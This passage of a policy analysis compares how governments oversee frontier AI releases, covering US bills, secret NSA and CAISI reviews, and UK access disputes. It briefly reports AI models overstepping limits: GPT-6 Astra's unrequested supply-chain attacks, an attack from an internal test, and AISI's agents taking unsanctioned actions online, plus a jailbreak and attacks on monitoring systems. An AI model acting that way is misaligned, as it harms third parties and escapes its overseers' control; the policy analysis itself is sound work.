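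The Chinese assessment deals mainly with the content a model generates. A national standard calls for a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and many of the listed risks concern politics, discrimination and privacy. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking. The rules also don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally or doesn't offer to the public in mainland China.

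The United Kingdom relies on voluntary tests by UK AISI. A developer that refuses a test faces no penalty and can release on schedule. It may still cooperate because the institute's testers are good at finding faults and their published results influence customers.

| Jurisdiction | Who decides on a release? | Main duty at or before release | Can officials stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The developer | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models | The Commission can require a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
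| China | The developer, once officials accept its filing | Complete a security assessment and file | Yes, by not accepting the filing or by suspending the service |
| United Kingdom | The developer | None specific to frontier models | There is no release-approval power |
| California, New York and Illinois | The developer | Publish safety information; Illinois adds audits | These laws create no release-approval power |

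California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they release each new frontier model, a report on it. Only the state's attorney general can sue for violations, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also requires independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies as the main difference between its law and the other two. These penalties are far smaller than the EU's. A company with billions in revenue might worry more about bad publicity than about a $1 million fine.

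Most countries have less control than the EU or China. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), co-led by researchers at Renmin University and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling deployment. The report recommends testing models for dangerous abilities before deployment if the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

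### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Congress had not passed any of the main proposals for frontier AI by the start of December 2026. The most developed one began in June as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have required independent audits of large developers every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also have permanently established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years.

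In return, the draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that software industry groups supported the draft, while the consumer group Public Citizen and the union federation AFL-CIO were among the critics of the limit on state laws. The draft also ordered a study of "jawboning", in which officials pressure companies without a formal order, and that study could examine the informal veto.

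Obernolte and Trahan didn't introduce the draft as a single bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that 11 bills containing most of it had cleared the House Science Committee by September, but none had reached the House floor. One of them would write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Like the state laws, the bill would make developers publish safety information. It would also require annual audits of large developers, and a licensed outside organisation would continuously assess the very largest. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary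 within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the limits on this power. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless it is renewed on a new finding. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for ending it. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

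These time limits wouldn't have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, since a provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days without renewal. But Anthropic would have known the reason for the order and what it had to do to get the order lifted. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official might still try to restrict a model under export law by citing a different reason.

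The June jailbreak probably would not have met the bill's standard. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. To account for marginal risk, the definition excludes information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's argument that other AI models could find the same flaws wouldn't fit this exclusion. The company might have had a stronger argument under a different clause, which covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available".

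Trahan has been revising the bill, which as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The revision she summarized on November 19 would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and as of November 26 Trahan had not released the new text.

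### Shutdown powers and mandatory review

Two other House bills would give officials more direct control. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Penalties for defying an emergency order would reach $20 million a day.

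The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack but might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies to systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

The American AI Security Act is the only one of these bills that comes close to requiring approval before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would check whether the model could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks, which would fill a gap in the June order. According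 to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model.

The review would take 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the wait would be at most 60 days unless the NSA finished on time and asked for changes that took longer. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His bill would depend on the NSA having enough testers of its own.

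| Proposal | Who decides? | Deadline | Power to stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | The developer, with outside auditors checking compliance | Audits every six months | Relies mainly on audits and fines | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | In committee; Trahan is revising it |
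| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Rules due 90 days after enactment | Shutdown after an incident, but no approval before release | In committee |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its recommendations | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline | In committee |

The FRONTIER Act looks easiest to defend in court, because the Secretary has to make a finding about a particular model and then justify it. The American AI Security Act would catch more problems before anyone outside the company could use a model, but it would delay every covered model, including the harmless ones. Congress could combine them by requiring early access for testers and letting officials block a release only through the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure.

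### The outlook after the November elections

Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu wants a vote on his bill before then. In January, Democrats will take control of both chambers, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate.

Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed independent audits before release and enforceable safety standards written by NIST. The audit rule could work as a disclosure duty or as a form of private licensing, depending on how she drafts it. If a failed audit could block a release, the auditor would have a power that the June order denies to the agencies. Her Republican counterpart, Ted Cruz, told reporters that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk",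 according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

Democrats can't pass most of these bills alone. They would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that usually end debate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override the veto. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that the administration has opposed binding safety mandates and that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. It predicts that bipartisan measures on children's online safety and chip exports will have the best chance of becoming law.

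## Sharing results with allies, lawmakers and the public

Congress is considering whether to make model reviews mandatory, but it has little public evidence about how the voluntary reviews have gone. The agencies that run them don't publish their rules or most of their results. They need to keep some of this information secret, but much less than they do now.

### What has to stay secret, and for how long

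A working exploit should stay secret until users have installed the patch, which may take months. After that, security researchers often publish the details so that others can learn from them. Test questions can become public once testers stop using them. A method for making a biological virus more dangerous may have to stay secret permanently, because no patch can make it harmless. A company's launch date is secret only until the launch, but its training methods may be valuable for years.

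Agencies can disclose that a review took place and still protect this information. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that the government keep particular technical results classified but publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. It also recommends that officials promptly announce any restriction that results from a review and give the basis for it.

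British practice suggests that a government tester can share more. AISI has published general lessons from attacking the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own models, although a careless report on that subject could help an intruder. It also reported on GPT-6 Astra's unrequested supply-chain attacks without explaining how to carry one out. To describe trends, the institute pools results across models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised one such finding, that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry.

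### A sample public summary

US agencies could publish something like this on the day a model reaches the public. The model, the company and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and developer | Example-5, from Example AI |
| Testing period | March 3 to March 28 (26 days) |
| Agencies involved | NSA and CAISI |
| Access given | Accounts with safeguards on and off; no copy of the weights |
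| Areas tested | Cyber, biology and chemistry |
| Amount of testing | 400 cyber attempts; 60 staff-days spent attacking the safeguards |
| Outcome | Release with conditions |
| Effect on the release | The developer strengthened a safeguard and launched 12 days late |
| Test of the final version | April 6 to April 8 |
| Early partners | 40 organisations: 15 in energy, 15 in finance and 10 in health |
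| Reviewers' interests | The NSA has a contract to use the developer's models; one official stood aside |
| Classified report | Sent to the House and Senate intelligence committees on April 10 |

An attacker would learn very little from this. The line about the strengthened safeguard reveals that an earlier version had a weakness, but the public never used that version. If early partners still had it, the agencies could withhold that line until the partners had switched. Lawmakers could compare companies and ask for an explanation if one developer's reviews regularly took 26 days and a rival's took eight.

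A review that stops a release is harder to publish, because naming the model would show foreign spies which company has something worth stealing. Officials could include the review in the yearly figures and name the model later. With only a handful of reviews a year, journalists might still work out which model it was, but they would learn much less than they usually do from leaks.

De Mooy suggests that the government could encourage developers to take part by letting them say that their models had completed the review. Customers might assume that a reviewed model is safe, so the summary would need to explain that testers can complete a review and still be worried.

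### The framework finalised in August

The framework for the voluntary reviews would answer many questions that the June order left open. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework at the start of August. De Mooy wrote on August 5 that the White House intended to keep it secret, and CBS News (2026) confirmed that it was still unpublished on September 10.

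Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that lawmakers had already criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested records about the framework and then sued federal agencies to get them, as Hale (2026) reported on September 3 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Less than two weeks later, the government had handed over 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy from the group, still thought that almost nobody knew what the framework contained (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The lawsuit may not produce much more, because the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold classified material and trade secrets.

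The public record therefore establishes only that the framework exists, is voluntary and concerns the hacking abilities of advanced American models. No official text confirms reports that it excludes open-weight models. The published accounts don't specify the conditions on government use of a model, how officials choose partners or what happens if a review runs late.

As Conner noted, it is also unclear who has read the document. The officials who wrote it have, and participating developers presumably know at least the terms that apply to them.

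Secrecy is harder to defend for the terms of a review than for the classified threshold. An adversary would gain almost nothing from learning how many days a review lasts or whether a developer can appeal. Unless the terms are published, a developer also can't tell whether a competitor has received better ones.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

The White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the new executive order. The instruction came from National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report (republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). CAISI kept testing models internally. The same sources said that White House officials had also ordered CAISI to take down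 its May announcement about agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which explains why reporters found the page missing.

The White House didn't deny the report. A spokeswoman said that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing. They were annoyed because they thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI already did. OpenAI and other companies urged the administration to preserve CAISI's role.

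Later events only partly fit the report. In July, CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and, jointly with AISI, Kimi K3. In October it helped write joint guidance on incidents involving AI agents, and the National Law Review covered the guidance that month. But in November the Associated Press found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. La Nación carried the full AP report under the title *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

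The instruction may have applied only to American models, or officials may have enforced it unevenly. If it applied only to American models, the public can read a government report on what a Chinese model does when someone asks it to attack a network, but not an equivalent report on the models that most American companies use. Foreign readers also have less reason to trust a tester that publishes findings only about its country's competitors.

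### The request to let US agencies test first

On September 25, the London newspaper City AM reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*). Politico had broken the story earlier. According to a Greek summary, enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, Politico's sources were a person with knowledge of the matter and a senior US official.

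Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which also recounts Politico's story, attributes the request to ONCD. The senior official said that the United States wanted to examine the models and secure its own systems before partners got the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

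Anthropic had not given UK AISI its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to include international partners as soon as possible. The government therefore probably influenced the decision, although Anthropic didn't say that officials had told it to leave out the British testers. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee and pointed out that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

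The request lasted less than three weeks after it became public. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credited the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Narayan announced the next day that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

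News reports disagree about what the White House had asked for. Politico reported that British testers had to wait until the US review ended. The Telegraph described a request not to share models with the institute at all before release, and LBC called it a ban. Politico's version has the best support, because officials from both countries described it to reporters. The effect could be the same either way, since a US review that ended on launch day would leave British testers no time before release.

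### What allies lose and what Washington gains

Suppose a developer finishes a model 45 days before its launch. If the American and British governments both start testing immediately, each has 45 days. If the British must wait for a 30-day American review, they have 15 days. That may be enough for standard tests, but skilled testers often need longer to find the most serious problems.

Waiting also delays repairs. In the earlier invented example, defenders start with 1,000 flaws and repair half of the remaining ones every 30 days. If attackers get an equally good model 90 days after American defenders do, the Americans will have 125 flaws left. British defenders who started 30 days later would have 250. The gap would be smaller in reality because both countries use much of the same software. The extra flaws would be in software that only British organisations use and in the way they set up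 their networks. Narayan said two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, which gives some idea of the backlog.

If AISI loses access to an American model, other countries are affected too, because AISI sees informing allied governments as part of its job. Americans may have to rely on the company that made the model to learn how dangerous it is, because British reports are the main government source for that information while US agencies keep their own assessments secret.

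An ally can also lose a model it already uses. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy when Anthropic's models went offline in June. They think the danger is still mostly in the future, because most successful intrusions result from basic security failures. But the danger grows as defenders come to depend on AI. Very few countries could build a replacement, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Among other measures, they recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee would be most useful if it included an export licence that stayed valid during a dispute between Washington and the developer.

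Washington benefits from going first because American agencies can start repairs before anyone abroad knows what the model can do, and fewer people have access while its abilities are still unclear. In September there was also a practical reason for caution, because UK AISI had still not resumed most of its testing after the July incident, in which its agents took unsanctioned actions on the real internet. None of the officials quoted in the reports gave this as a reason.

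The official's stated reason fits some partners better than others. A foreign bank that receives a model early might learn about flaws in American systems, so there is a case for making it wait. A government tester reports what it finds, which also helps the United States. The two countries agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI. They could return to that arrangement by letting both governments test at the same time and delaying access only for foreign organisations that would use the model for their own purposes. This would preserve most of Washington's head start and give it a second assessment of the model.

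### Reviewers with an interest in the result

The NSA wants to use the models it reviews, which gives it less reason to finish a review quickly. It could also be too lenient, because if it relied heavily on one company's model, it might hesitate to report a fault that would take the model out of service. The NSA hasn't disclosed which models it uses, so there is no evidence that either has happened.

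The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same director sets and applies the standard. That objection holds even if everyone at the NSA acts in good faith, because a badly designed benchmark could let dangerous models through for years before anyone noticed.

Disputes between officials and a company create another conflict of interest. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which is still in court with Anthropic over the supply-chain-risk designation. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials thought the administration's feud with the company was also why the White House pushed out Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher who briefly led CAISI in April. His appointment had the opposite problem, since he would have been testing his former employer's models, but ordinary ethics rules could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic.

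The White House has asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics of the request told the Associated Press that they feared officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, and both groups could be right.

### Checking the reviewers

| Remedy | What it could reveal | Main cost or weakness |
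|---|---|---|
| Classified briefings for Congress | Long delays or unequal treatment of companies | Members can't tell the public what they learn |
| An inspector general | Broken rules and undeclared interests | Usually reports after the release |
| Independent assessors | Technical mistakes in the benchmark | Adds time to every review |
| Written reasons and an appeal | Decisions with little evidence behind them | Takes staff time, and secret evidence is hard to contest |
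| A separate civilian tester | Results that another agency would rather ignore | Needs its own money, staff and secure facilities |

Classified briefings for lawmakers are the quickest to arrange, since the intelligence committees already receive secret information and have cleared staff. They work best alongside published figures, such as review times, because a member who can say only that something worries her has little influence. If the figures show an unexplained 90-day review, she can demand an answer.

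An inspector general can read files and interview staff, which Congress often struggles to do. De Mooy proposes that an agency that fails to publish its required reports should have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and that the programme should expire after repeated failures unless lawmakers renew it. But the president can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025.

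Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan for independent assessors, the Pentagon would choose the research centres. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, MITRE's national security centre and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres would work much like the independent assessors who check cloud services before government agencies approve them. They already work for the agencies responsible for the benchmark, so they could start quickly, but a laboratory that depends on Pentagon contracts may be slow to tell the NSA that its test is wrong. The federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does. This would cost little and could start before anyone settled the harder question of who should test the models.

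De Mooy's proposal for written reasons would help developers most. Each review would end in one of five ways: approval, approval with conditions, a limited release, a delay of fixed length or a restriction under a named law. If time ran out without a decision, the developer could go ahead. Officials who had to choose from that list would find it harder to keep a company waiting with informal phone calls. The developer could also appeal to a different part of the government, but a two-month appeal would be of little use if competitors might overtake the model within three months.

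Leaving review with the intelligence agencies has serious advantages. The NSA knows how foreign hackers work and which American systems they are targeting, and it can compare a model's abilities with secret tools that a civilian tester may never see. Its staff already have clearances and secure buildings. Each additional reviewer increases the risk that an exploit or a copy of the model will leak. A civilian agency would also have to rely on the NSA for much of the knowledge needed to design a realistic test.

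These are good reasons for the NSA to write the secret tests and help interpret the results, but not for it to control what the public learns as well. In Britain, UK AISI is part of the science and technology department and publishes many of its findings. Specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, help with the work. CAISI could do the same job in the United States, but it would need a permanent director, clear authority to publish and far more than its current $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.
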